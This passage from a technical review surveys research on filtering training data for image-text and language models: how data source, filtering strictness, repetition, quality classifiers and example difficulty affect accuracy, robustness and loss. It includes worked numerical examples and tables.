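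They then removed most of the language from YFCC, a dataset of 15 million captioned Flickr photographs on which CLIP training does produce robust models. They trained a network on the images alone, then taught it classes using 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The network reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shifts, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models also had similar effective robustness.

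Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from a more diverse training distribution. Their experiments strongly support the claim that the training distribution is responsible, but they are weaker evidence that its diversity is the reason, because YFCC and ImageNet differ in many other ways.

### Mixing sources

Combining several web sources does not necessarily give the most robust model. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Quality Not Quantity* with six sources of 5 to 15 million image-text pairs each, including LAION, YFCC, Wikipedia, the forum site Reddit and the photo agency Shutterstock. No source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, and Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Wikipedia's careful curation gave it no consistent advantage.

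Nguyen and colleagues found that models trained on a mix of YFCC and LAION had effective robustness between that of models trained on 15 million pairs from YFCC alone and from LAION alone. This held both when the mix had 7.5 million pairs from each source and when it had all 30 million pairs.

They explain the result with a model of two classes, in which each dataset has a direction $\theta$ along which the classes differ and a signal-to-noise ratio $\rho$. Let $\theta$ be the direction for the training data, $\theta_1$ and $\rho_1$ describe the reference test, and $\theta_2$ and $\rho_2$ the shifted one. With many dimensions and examples, the two accuracies satisfy approximately

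$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{\rho_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{\rho_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1).$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns an accuracy into a number of standard deviations, which is 0 for 50% and 1 for 84%. The fraction is the slope of a line, and a slope closer to 1 means a model loses less accuracy under the shift. The number of training examples doesn't appear in the fraction, so more data from the same source moves a model along the line without making the line steeper.

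As an invented example, suppose both tests have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Source A has a cosine of 0.8 with the reference test and 0.4 with the shifted one, so its slope is 0.5. Source B has a cosine of 0.6 with both, so its slope is 1. A model with 84% accuracy on the reference test would get 69% on the shifted test if trained on A and 84% if trained on B. An equal mixture averages the two directions, which gives a slope of $(0.4+0.6)/(0.8+0.6)\approx 0.71$ and 76% accuracy on the shifted test.

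Adding a source can still raise accuracy on a shifted test. The larger mixture may move the model further along its line, and a source with a steeper line will improve a poor starting dataset. Sources with steeper lines may explain why extra datasets helped Gokhale and colleagues' question-answering model much more on new domains than in-domain.

### Does filtering raise effective robustness?

Nguyen and colleagues also used their two-class model to explain CLIP-score filtering. They assumed that an existing model has a steeper line than a model trained on the unfiltered data, and that a filter is more likely to keep examples that agree better with the existing model. They proved that training on the filtered data then gives a slope between those of the two models. They call this a candidate explanation because nobody had shown that OpenAI's CLIP had a steeper line than a model trained on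 unfiltered Common Crawl.

As a rough check, a line through DataComp's two unfiltered models on the $\Phi^{-1}$ scale predicts 47.8% accuracy on the shifted tests for the smaller CLIP-filtered model in the table, which got 47.4%. It predicts 65.3% for the larger one, which got 65.5%. So CLIP-score filtering seems to have made the models better at recognising images in general, without reducing how much accuracy they lose under a shift. Selecting images that resemble ImageNet's gave 45.4%, about two points below the line, probably because this selection helps more on ImageNet than on sketches or household photographs.

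Two models are a weak basis for drawing a line, and they differ in size. The check also doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem's assumption about OpenAI's CLIP may not hold for this pool.

### Why removing mismatched pairs lowers the error

Pareek, Oh and Du (2025), in *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, worked out how much filtering can gain when some captions belong to the wrong image. In their model, an image $x$ and a caption $\tilde x$ each express $r$ hidden concepts, plus noise:

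$$x = Uz+\xi, \qquad \tilde x = \tilde U\tilde z+\tilde\xi.$$

In a fraction $\eta$ of the pairs, the image and caption have the same concepts, so $z=\tilde z$. In the others, $z$ and $\tilde z$ are unrelated. The learner has to recover $U$ and $\tilde U$, which describe how concepts appear in images and in text.

With linear encoders, contrastive learning amounts to averaging the products $x\tilde x^{T}$ over all $n$ pairs. A matched pair contributes $U\tilde U^{T}$ on average and a mismatched pair contributes zero, so if a fraction $\eta$ of the pairs are matched, the signal shrinks to $\eta\,U\tilde U^{T}$. The random error in the average is still about $1/\sqrt n$, so the error relative to the signal is about $1/(\eta\sqrt n)$.

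A perfect filter would leave $\eta n$ pairs with the full signal, so the error would be about $1/\sqrt{\eta n}$. If only a tenth of the captions match, this is about a third of the error without a filter, and a learner without a filter would need ten times as many pairs to reach the same error.

Real filters don't know which pairs match. Pareek and colleagues analyse one that trains a teacher on half of the data, scores the other half with it, keeps pairs above a threshold and trains a new model on those. With the best threshold and enough data, and leaving out factors for the noise, the error is at most about

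$$\sqrt{\frac{r\,d}{n}}\;\min\Big\{\frac{1}{\sqrt\eta},\; r\Big\},$$

where $d$ is the larger of the two input dimensions. The first option in the brackets grows with the fraction of mismatched pairs, as for a perfect filter. The second doesn't depend on $\eta$ at all, and it takes over when fewer than about one pair in $r^2$ matches.

A filter can do this well because some mismatched captions happen to fit their images. A caption written for one photograph of a dog on a beach may describe another just as well. The teacher will give that mismatched pair a high score, though a perfect filter would discard it.

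The theory assumes linear encoders, Gaussian noise and captions that mismatch at random, and it defines error as a distance between sets of directions rather than the share of images misclassified. But Pareek and colleagues point to earlier experiments on real image-text data in which accuracy also fell more slowly with filtering than without it as the share of clean pairs declined.

### When good data wears out

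In DataComp, the length of training, measured in pairs, always equaled the size of the pool. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, kept a pool of 128 million pairs and varied the length of training from 32 million to 640 million pairs. They measured zero-shot accuracy, averaged over 18 classification and retrieval tasks.

After training on 128 million image-text pairs, counting repeats, a model that used only the tenth of the pool kept by a LAION-style filter scored 7.5 points higher than a model that used the whole pool. Beyond about 450 million pairs, using the whole pool was better. By that point, training had used each filtered pair about 35 times, but each pair in the unfiltered pool only three or four times.

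Goyal and colleagues describe the wear with a formula for the error $y$ after $n$ examples, $y = an^{b}+d$. Here $d$ is an error that no amount of the data removes, and a more negative $b$ means that the error falls faster. Each time a model sees an example again, $b$ moves closer to zero:

$$b_{k+1} = b\left(\tfrac12\right)^{k/\tau},$$

where $k$ is the number of earlier passes and $\tau$ is the number of passes after which the value of the data halves.

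They divided part of the pool into tenths by quality and fitted the formula to ImageNet error. In the best tenth, $b$ was about $-0.18$, so ten times as much fresh data would cut the removable error by 34%. In the fourth-best tenth, $b$ was about $-0.10$, so it would cut that error by 21%. But after four passes, the best tenth was less useful than the fourth-best tenth was on its first pass.

How strictly to filter therefore depends on how long the model trains. Goyal and colleagues estimated that keeping the top 10% of the data is best up to about 100 million examples seen, the top 20% up to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. They ranked the data using T-MARS, which hides any text inside an image before computing its CLIP score. Without that step, an image with its caption printed on it can score highly even if it shows nothing else worth learning.

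The crossing points apply to this pool and wouldn't scale in proportion to its size. Contrastive learning compares each image with many captions, so the number of possible new comparisons grows faster than the pool. Goyal and colleagues note that with a pool ten times as large, the unfiltered data might overtake the filtered data only after many more passes.

### Language models trained on an unfiltered crawl

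Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, asked whether language models need a filter at all when compute is plentiful. They drew random samples from a version of Common Crawl with 240 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The smallest sample had about 670 million, and they passed it through five filters:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
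|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338m |
| Repetition | Pages with few repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304m |
| English | Pages that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189m |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these and similar rules | 13% | 87m |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages without duplicates that a quality classifier prefers | 2.1% | 14m |

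They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the data for as long as it helped and adjusting the settings to limit overfitting. Across all experiments, the models ranged from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. The main measure was loss on three cleaner collections of English text. Loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the token that actually comes next.

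At 15 million parameters, training on the unfiltered pool gave worse results than training with any of the four looser filters, and longer training seemed unlikely to change that. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered pool eventually gave the lowest loss. The best model had a billion parameters and a loss of 3.37, equivalent to choosing among about 29 equally likely tokens.

This result is more striking because all three test collections consist of filtered or generated English, which is closer to the filtered training data than to a raw crawl. The strictest filter was at a disadvantage because it left so little text, but the unfiltered pool still did better when Mohri and colleagues gave that filter 100 million tokens.

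The results show that with enough compute, a model could also learn something from the 87% of the crawl that RefinedWeb leaves out. They don't show that the filters choose badly, because the filters were compared with the full pool and not with random subsets. A random 13% of the crawl might well have been worse than RefinedWeb's 13%.

Mohri and colleagues also found roughly the same trends on three small benchmarks of science and everyday reasoning, but those results were much noisier. The evidence for dropping the filter therefore comes mostly from measurements of loss, whereas DataComp and the paper by Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy on tasks.

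### Adding nonsense

To see how much bad data a model can tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670 million tokens: random strings of letters arranged like words, and more web pages with their words in random order.

Adding random strings or shuffled pages to the original pool hurt the smallest model. The damage from random strings shrank as models grew. Shuffled pages improved a model with 330 million parameters, even when the shuffled text was several times as large as the original pool. Only the largest addition, eight times the size of the pool, had not yet helped when training ended.

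A shuffled page still contains information. If a page states that the capital of France is Paris, shuffling leaves "France", "capital" and "Paris" close together. The shuffled pages also came from outside the original sample, so the model got new facts and vocabulary in a damaged form. The advantage disappeared on the first token of a document, where the model can't yet tell whether the text is shuffled.

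### Projecting to the whole crawl

The larger the unfiltered pool, the more passes it takes to outperform RefinedWeb. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three through 2 billion and ten through 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. For a model with 80 million parameters, the 10-billion-token pool never outperformed RefinedWeb.

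Mohri and colleagues used these crossing points to estimate the compute at which the full pool of 240 trillion tokens would beat RefinedWeb. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes through the pool. Both came out near $10^{30}$ operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. At 600 tokens per parameter, that much compute would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters for about 40 passes through the pool.

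The projection is very uncertain because it extrapolates from 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times as large, and it covers only one filter and one type of network. A full crawl also contains more duplicates than a small sample. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is limited, which for now includes every model trained on a whole crawl.

### Why larger models tolerate junk

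Mohri and colleagues offer a simple model of why size matters. Several tasks generate the data, and each has inputs that don't overlap with those of the others. A linear model of rank $r$ has to predict the outputs of all of them, and rank limits how many independent patterns it can represent. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_\rho$ measure the strength of the patterns in the combined data, the lowest possible error is

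$$\sum_{j=r+1}^{\rho}\sigma_j^2 + \text{noise}.$$

The model fits the $r$ strongest patterns and misses the rest. Suppose two patterns are equally learnable, one in useful text and one in junk, and junk makes up 80% of the data. Then $\sigma^2$ is 0.8 for junk and 0.2 for useful text. A rank-1 model learns only the junk, so removing the junk would help it a great deal. A rank-2 model learns both and gains nothing from a filter.

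This explains why junk stops doing harm, but not why shuffled pages help. The argument assumes unlimited data and unrelated tasks, so the junk contains no information about the useful text. In the experiments, shuffled pages presumably helped when good text was scarce because of what the two kinds of text have in common.

### When a filter should help, and false content

A second calculation gives a condition for when filtering helps. It treats a large, well-trained model as if it predicted by looking up training examples similar to the current input and giving each possible answer the share of them that support it. Let $P$ be the share that support the right answer. If a filter keeps a fraction $a$ of those examples and a fraction $b$ of the similar examples that support wrong answers, the new share is

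$$P' = \frac{aP}{aP+b(1-P)}.$$

Filtering helps only if $b$ is smaller than $a$. This depends on whether the filter separates right from wrong among similar examples, not on how tidy the text looks. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of the right examples and 5% of the wrong ones. If half of the similar examples were right before filtering, two-thirds are right afterwards. If 90% were right before, the share rises only to about 95%. A very strict filter may remove nearly all the relevant examples, including the right ones, and make the prediction worse.

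Mohri and colleagues therefore make an exception for false content. A model of any size should be expected to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if that claim appears often in its training data. They argue that such content is rare in Common Crawl. For questions in four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, they searched for pages with matching keywords and had a language model judge whether each page supported or refuted the right answer. On average, between 2.0 and 5.9 pages per question supported it, depending on the subject, and at most 0.23 refuted it.

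That check was small and covered subjects with unusual keywords, where false claims may be rarer than in subjects like nutrition or politics. The crawl also dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-written text.

### Quality classifiers

Many web datasets rely on a quality classifier, as DCLM-Baseline does in its last step. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied what such classifiers select. They trained a logistic regression to tell a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, then kept the crawled pages it scored as most similar to that collection. They always kept enough text to train without repetition, so their results don't include the decline in the value of repeated data that Goyal and colleagues found.

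Stricter filtering generally raised the accuracy of 350-million-parameter models on ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. One exception was a collection of mathematical web pages, where very strict filtering lowered accuracy, probably because the selected pages were too specialised. But for most collections, loss on the high-quality collection itself fell and then rose as the filter became stricter, and for two of them the strictest filters gave a higher loss than no filter.

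The classifier's score explains the difference. With ideal training it depends on the ratio

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{HQ}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{web}}(x)},$$

so a page can score highly because it is common in the high-quality collection or because it is rare on the web. The filter favours pages that are unlike ordinary web text, and these match only part of the collection. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one collection into ten parts by score, stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring part was also the most similar to ARC-Easy.

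Another experiment used a filter to build a high-quality set large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set reached 50.1% accuracy. A model trained instead on a second, much stricter selection from the crawl, with the set used only as a guide, reached 53.8%.

If a filter can raise accuracy on a benchmark while raising the loss on good text, the lower loss that Mohri and colleagues found without a filter doesn't guarantee better answers. Their study and that of Nait Saada and colleagues also differ in how often they repeat data, so the two don't contradict each other. Nait Saada and colleagues describe the classifiers mainly as a way to fit training data to common benchmarks, and recommend using them to remove bad pages rather than to select only a tiny share of the best ones.

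A document's style also affects its quality score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) found that rewriting web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles raised their scores, so someone who wants to plant bad text in a training set can use this kind of rewriting to get it past the filter.

### Resistance to attack

None of the main web-filtering experiments described here tested models under adversarial attack. Fang and colleagues deliberately tested only natural shifts, as did Nguyen and colleagues, and the other researchers measured either loss or accuracy without an attack, so we can't assume that the gains from filtering extend to robust accuracy. Better-chosen web data probably wouldn't give much resistance to attacks on its own, since Carmon and colleagues' extra photographs gave none without adversarial training.

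## Why filtering helps on one task and hurts on another

Training on the examples that AFLite keeps can give higher or lower accuracy on new domains than training on all the data or on a random subset of the same size. The table gives percent accuracy on three tests, with the HANS figures averaged over the three crude rules. For digits, Gokhale and colleagues plotted the random-subset result without giving a number.

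| Test | Share kept | All data | Filtered | Random | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 33% | 46.1 | 59.6 | 30.0 | filtered, all, random |
| ImageNet-A | 40% | 20.6 | 10.4 | 8.5 | all, filtered, random |
| Digits | 10% | 46.0 | 33.7 | between the two | all, random, filtered |

A good explanation has to account for all three rows. The four candidates are whether the shortcut that the filter removes fails on the test, whether the remaining data still cover the task, how many wrong labels the filter keeps, and how much data there was before filtering.

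### Tests that break the removed shortcut

HANS tests whether a model relies on word overlap, a shortcut that AFLite weakens in SNLI. That shortcut gives the wrong answer on every HANS pair that Le Bras and colleagues scored.

The advantage disappears on tests that measure something different. Le Bras and colleagues measured accuracy on the world-knowledge questions in NLI Diagnostics and found 56.4% after training on a random third of SNLI, 53.9% after training on the filtered third, and 51.8% after training on all of it.

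ImageNet-A consists of photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, so shortcuts that ImageNet classifiers share tend to fail on it. AFLite also kept more varied images, such as a butterfly's cocoon and chickadees in unusual poses. Both facts are consistent with the filtered data's small gain over a random subset, but neither explains why accuracy was half of what it was with the full data.

No MNIST image has a coloured background, so filtering MNIST can't prepare a network for one. By this explanation, filtered and random subsets should do equally well on digits, but the filtered ones did worse.

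### How much of the task is left

SNLI is highly redundant, at least for a pretrained model. RoBERTa's in-domain accuracy fell only about four points when it was trained on a random sixth of the pairs. Training on a random 40% of ImageNet lowered EfficientNet-B7's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.8% and ResNet-50's from 79.2% to 68.9%. Le Bras and colleagues add that ImageNet has many classes and a skewed distribution of images, which makes a good small subset harder to find. They kept more pairs for the HANS experiment than for their stricter benchmark because, they say, seeing more of the task helps to some degree on new domains.

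*Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect of pretraining. An image model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, did at least as well when trained further on only the hardest 10% of CIFAR-10 as when trained further on all of it.

Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet needed far more of the data. Sorscher and colleagues compared ten ways of scoring an image's difficulty. With the best ones, networks needed about 80% of the images to come close to the accuracy they reached with the full dataset. One of the best was a memorisation score, which measures how much more likely a network is to label an image correctly if it trained on that image. With the full dataset, the right label was among the network's top five guesses 90.8% of the time. This fell to 90.7% with the 80% of images that scored highest on memorisation, and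 to 89.0% with the top 60%. Random subsets of those sizes gave 89.9% and 88.2%.

Coverage therefore explains why training on the full data worked better on ImageNet-A and digits, where the networks had no pretraining. But pretraining doesn't always make up for the coverage that filtering removes. BERT was pretrained, and filtering its question-answering data still lowered its in-domain score by 14 points.

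That filter, like the digit filter, kept only a tenth of the examples. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that selecting examples by a score is generally unsuitable when keeping 30% of the data or less. The filters for HANS and ImageNet-A kept slightly more than 30%. The pretrained model that needed only 10% of CIFAR-10 is an exception, so 30% is at best a rough guide.

Filters can also remove too much of one class. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning ImageNet by any of the scores they tried made the classes less balanced, whether they removed the easy images or the hard ones. They had to keep at least half the images each class would have had if all classes were pruned equally. A balanced selection of 1,000 digits has 100 of each, but a filter that removes easy images could leave only a handful of 1s if most 1s score as very easy.

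### Why ambiguous examples alone can fail to train a model

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, scored examples by how a model's predictions changed during training. After each of $E$ passes through the data, they recorded the probability $p_e$ that the model gave to an example's correct label. The mean of these probabilities is the example's confidence, and their standard deviation is its variability:

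$$\hat\mu = \frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac1E\sum_{e=1}^{E}(p_e-\hat\mu)^2}.$$

Three invented examples show the kinds that they distinguished:

| Kind | Probability after each pass | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.80, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Hard to learn | 0.05, 0.10, 0.04, 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

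Most examples in the datasets they studied were easy to learn. They trained RoBERTa on a third of each dataset, comparing different ways of choosing that third, and tested it on new domains. WSC is an older set of problems similar to WinoGrande's. In QNLI, the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, and the out-of-domain test adds misleading sentences. The table gives percent accuracy.

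| Training data | WinoGrande, tested on WSC | SNLI, tested on Diagnostics | QNLI, tested on misleading passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 86.0 | 61.8 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 85.6 | 60.4 | 78.3 |
| Hardest-to-learn third | 87.2 | 62.0 | 83.3 |
| Most ambiguous third | 87.6 | 63.5 | 83.9 |

The order is the same as on HANS, although WSC and NLI Diagnostics weren't designed to defeat one particular shortcut. Training on a difficult third of the data can therefore help a pretrained language model more generally, though it gains only about two points over training on all the data. On WSC, the third that AFLite selected gave 86.6%, slightly less than the ambiguous third.

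RoBERTa trained well on the most ambiguous 25% of WinoGrande, but with 17% or less it did no better than guessing, even after several restarts. Random subsets of the same sizes worked until they shrank to 1%. When Swayamdipta and colleagues replaced a tenth of the 17% set with easy examples, training succeeded, and in-domain accuracy was higher than with a random subset. On WSC, however, the mixture was no better than the random subset.

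Easy examples seem to help a model start learning. Early in training, the model needs a pattern that lowers its loss on many examples at once, and a small set of ambiguous examples may not contain one. The digit network still reached 95% accuracy in-domain, so it did learn, but losing most of the easy images may have made it harder to find such a pattern.

### Wrong labels among the hard examples

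A mislabelled example is usually hard to predict, so a filter that removes easy examples tends to keep it. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, of which 900 are easy, 60 are hard but correctly labelled, and 40 are mislabelled. If a filter removes all the easy examples, the mislabelled share rises from 4% to 40%. If it removes only enough easy examples to leave a third of the dataset, the share rises to 12%. In a random subset of either size, the share stays at about 4%.

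Swayamdipta and colleagues used confidence scores to look for wrong labels. They flipped the labels of 1% of the WinoGrande examples, all easy ones, and found that the scores for those examples fell after retraining. A simple confidence-based classifier then flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's 500,000 pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged pairs without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 4% of the others.

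By those figures, about 6% of SNLI is mislabelled or ambiguous. If AFLite had kept all of these pairs, they would make up about 18% of the third of the dataset that it retained. This is a rough estimate from 100 pairs, but it suggests that filtering can help on HANS even when it somewhat raises the share of bad labels.

AFLite sometimes removes mislabeled examples. Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some points that carried the planted shortcut in their synthetic rings, and AFLite removed most of them. If the shortcut still matched the new labels, a linear classifier would have classified those points easily. AFLite would likewise remove examples mislabeled by an annotator who follows the same crude rule as the model, but it would usually keep random mistakes.

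Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the digit result. MNIST has very few of them, and if the tenth of the data used for training had been badly mislabelled, the network would probably not have classified 95% of ordinary test digits correctly.

### The best examples depend on the amount of data

Sorscher and colleagues worked out when hard examples are worth keeping, using a linear classifier called a perceptron. A teacher perceptron with weights $T$ labels $P$ examples, each with $N$ Gaussian features, so that $y=\mathrm{sign}(T\cdot x)$. A second perceptron, the probe, trains briefly and ends up with weights $J$. Its margin on an example is

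$$m = J\cdot(y\,x).$$

An example with a large margin is easy, because the probe classifies it correctly and it lies far from the probe's decision boundary. Sorscher and colleagues kept a fraction $f$ of the examples, either those with the smallest margins or those with the largest, and trained a new perceptron on them.

When $P/N$ was small, the easiest examples worked best, and the hardest gave worse results than random ones. The hardest examples worked best when $P/N$ was large. A ResNet-18 trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 showed the same switch.

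A simplified case shows why easy examples work better when data are scarce. Suppose 100 of 500 examples are kept, each with 100 features, and a learner averages $y\,x$ over those 100 to estimate the direction of $T$. Each example contributes a signal equal to its distance from the true boundary, plus noise in the other 99 directions. The noise in the average is about 1 whichever examples are kept. The easiest fifth has an average distance of about 1.76, which gives a test error of about 16%. The average distance is about 0.80 for a random fifth and 0.13 for the hardest fifth, and the errors rise to about 29% and 46%.

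With plentiful data, the learned boundary is already nearly right, so easy examples add little. The remaining mistakes lie in a thin wedge between the learned boundary and the true one, where only hard examples fall. The averaging learner doesn't benefit from this because it weights all examples equally, but the perceptron in the paper finds the boundary with the widest margin, which depends on the examples nearest the boundary.

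With randomly chosen examples, the error falls in proportion to $1/P$, where $P$ is the number of training examples. If researchers filter more strictly as the dataset grows, the error can fall at least exponentially with the number of examples kept. If they keep the filtering fraction $f$ fixed, the error eventually goes back to falling in proportion to $1/P$.

This gain also requires an accurate probe. If the probe's boundary is 10° from the true one, which means it misclassifies about 6% of examples, keeping less than 24% of a large dataset brings no further benefit. At 20°, the limit is 46%. By the same formula, a filter that keeps only 10% needs a probe within about 4° of the true boundary. These figures are for perceptrons with Gaussian inputs, not real filters, but they are another reason to be wary of removing 90% of a dataset.

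The amount of starting data correctly predicts whether filtered or random subsets do better in all three rows of the first table. SNLI and ImageNet are large, while the digit network started with only 10,000 images. The theory mainly compares subsets of the same size, so it doesn't explain why filtering beat the full data on HANS, where the broken shortcut is the better explanation. It is also easy to find an explanation that fits three cases after seeing the results. A direct test would be to run AFLite on all 60,000 MNIST training images and see whether the filtered subsets then beat the random ones.

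Sorscher and colleagues also tested ImageNet networks on 17 sets of distorted or restyled images. Average accuracy was 58.2% with all the training data and 57.4% after they removed the easiest 40%. This drop is much smaller than the one on ImageNet-A, but they had no random subset for comparison.

### Imperfect labels and newer tests

In *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025) extended this theory to training labels that come from a slightly wrong rule. They proved that, with abundant data and an accurate score, it is best to keep hard examples if the labels are accurate and easy ones if they aren't. In their simulations, a small hard subset beat the full dataset when data were plentiful and labels were good. Otherwise, the full dataset was best.

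Poor labels have this effect because the errors of a slightly wrong labelling rule are concentrated near the boundary. If the rule is 18° from the true one, 10% of all labels are wrong, but about 42% are wrong among the hardest tenth of examples.

Dohmatob and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, used it to label and score images, and trained a new network on the images they selected. Keeping easy images worked better when the first network had trained on 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had trained on 1.2 million. The first network also labelled images less accurately when it had trained on fewer, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the amount of data from the effect of label quality.

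Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain two results from early 2025 on AIME, a mathematics competition. In the first, the language model Qwen2.5-32B scored 56.7% after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully chosen problems, and 53.3% after fine-tuning on the full pool of 59,000 they were chosen from. In the second, accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 28.4% with 1,000 training examples to 64.9% with a million. They suggest that the model had already mastered the typical questions but not the hardest ones. The evidence is thin. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the first difference amounts to one question, and the larger training sets came from different sources.

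### Filtering for adversarial training

Adversarial training seems to need the easy examples. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) scored CIFAR-10 images by how often a network misclassified them during training, then removed a fifth of the images from adversarial training. The table gives percent accuracy.

| Training images | In-domain | Under attack |
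|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Without the 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
| Without the 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Both filtered sets had 40,000 images, so the 3.65-point difference in accuracy under attack comes from which images were kept. Removing the hardest images improved robust accuracy but lowered in-domain accuracy by 2.5 points.

The effect was much stronger when Lee and colleagues trained on only 10,000 images. With ordinary training, the easiest images gave 78.46% in-domain accuracy and the hardest gave 77.60%. With adversarial training, the easiest gave 39.56% robust accuracy and the hardest gave only 8.68%, which is worse than guessing at random among ten classes.

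One explanation is that a hard image already lies close to the decision boundary, so an attack easily pushes it across, and the network can fit the image only by memorising it. One test of this explanation compared networks trained with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Networks trained with these images could classify nearly all of them correctly under attack, while networks trained without them could classify almost none. Giving the 5,000 hardest images random labels barely changed robust accuracy on the test set, but giving random labels to the 5,000 easiest lowered it.

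These results fit the theory about the amount of data. Adversarial training needs more examples than ordinary training, so 50,000 images can be plenty for ordinary training but too few for adversarial training. Robust accuracy still began to fall once more than the hardest 20% of images were removed, and the best cutoff depended on the strength of the attack. Lee and colleagues therefore propose keeping every image and using softer labels for the harder ones.

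### What to measure before filtering

The easiest first step is to train on random subsets of several sizes, such as 10%, 30% and 100% of the data. If accuracy is nearly the same at 30% as at 100%, the dataset is redundant and a filter could remove many examples with little loss of accuracy. If accuracy is much lower at 30%, any filter will have to make up for a large loss from removing data.

Researchers can check for a shortcut by training a model on only part of each input, such as the hypothesis or the background. They also need a few hundred labelled examples from the new domain to check whether the shortcut fails there. Gokhale and colleagues point out that it is hard to decide whether to filter, or how much, without knowing the test domains. If the shortcut is known and labelled, balancing the groups is more targeted than AFLite.

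Two checks on the filtered set take little time. One is to count the examples in each class. The other is to relabel about 100 kept and 100 removed examples by hand, without looking at the original labels. If the original labels are wrong much more often in the kept examples than in the removed ones, the filter is too strict or its score is selecting mislabeled examples.

The main experiment should compare the full data with equal-size sets of easy, hard and random examples, and with a hard set in which easy examples replace a tenth of the data. Each comparison should be repeated over several training runs, because scores on tests like HANS vary widely between them. Researchers who care about attacks should measure in-domain, out-of-domain and robust accuracy on the same trained models. If they plan to use adversarial training, they should use it in this comparison too, because a subset that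 works well with ordinary training can fail completely under attack.
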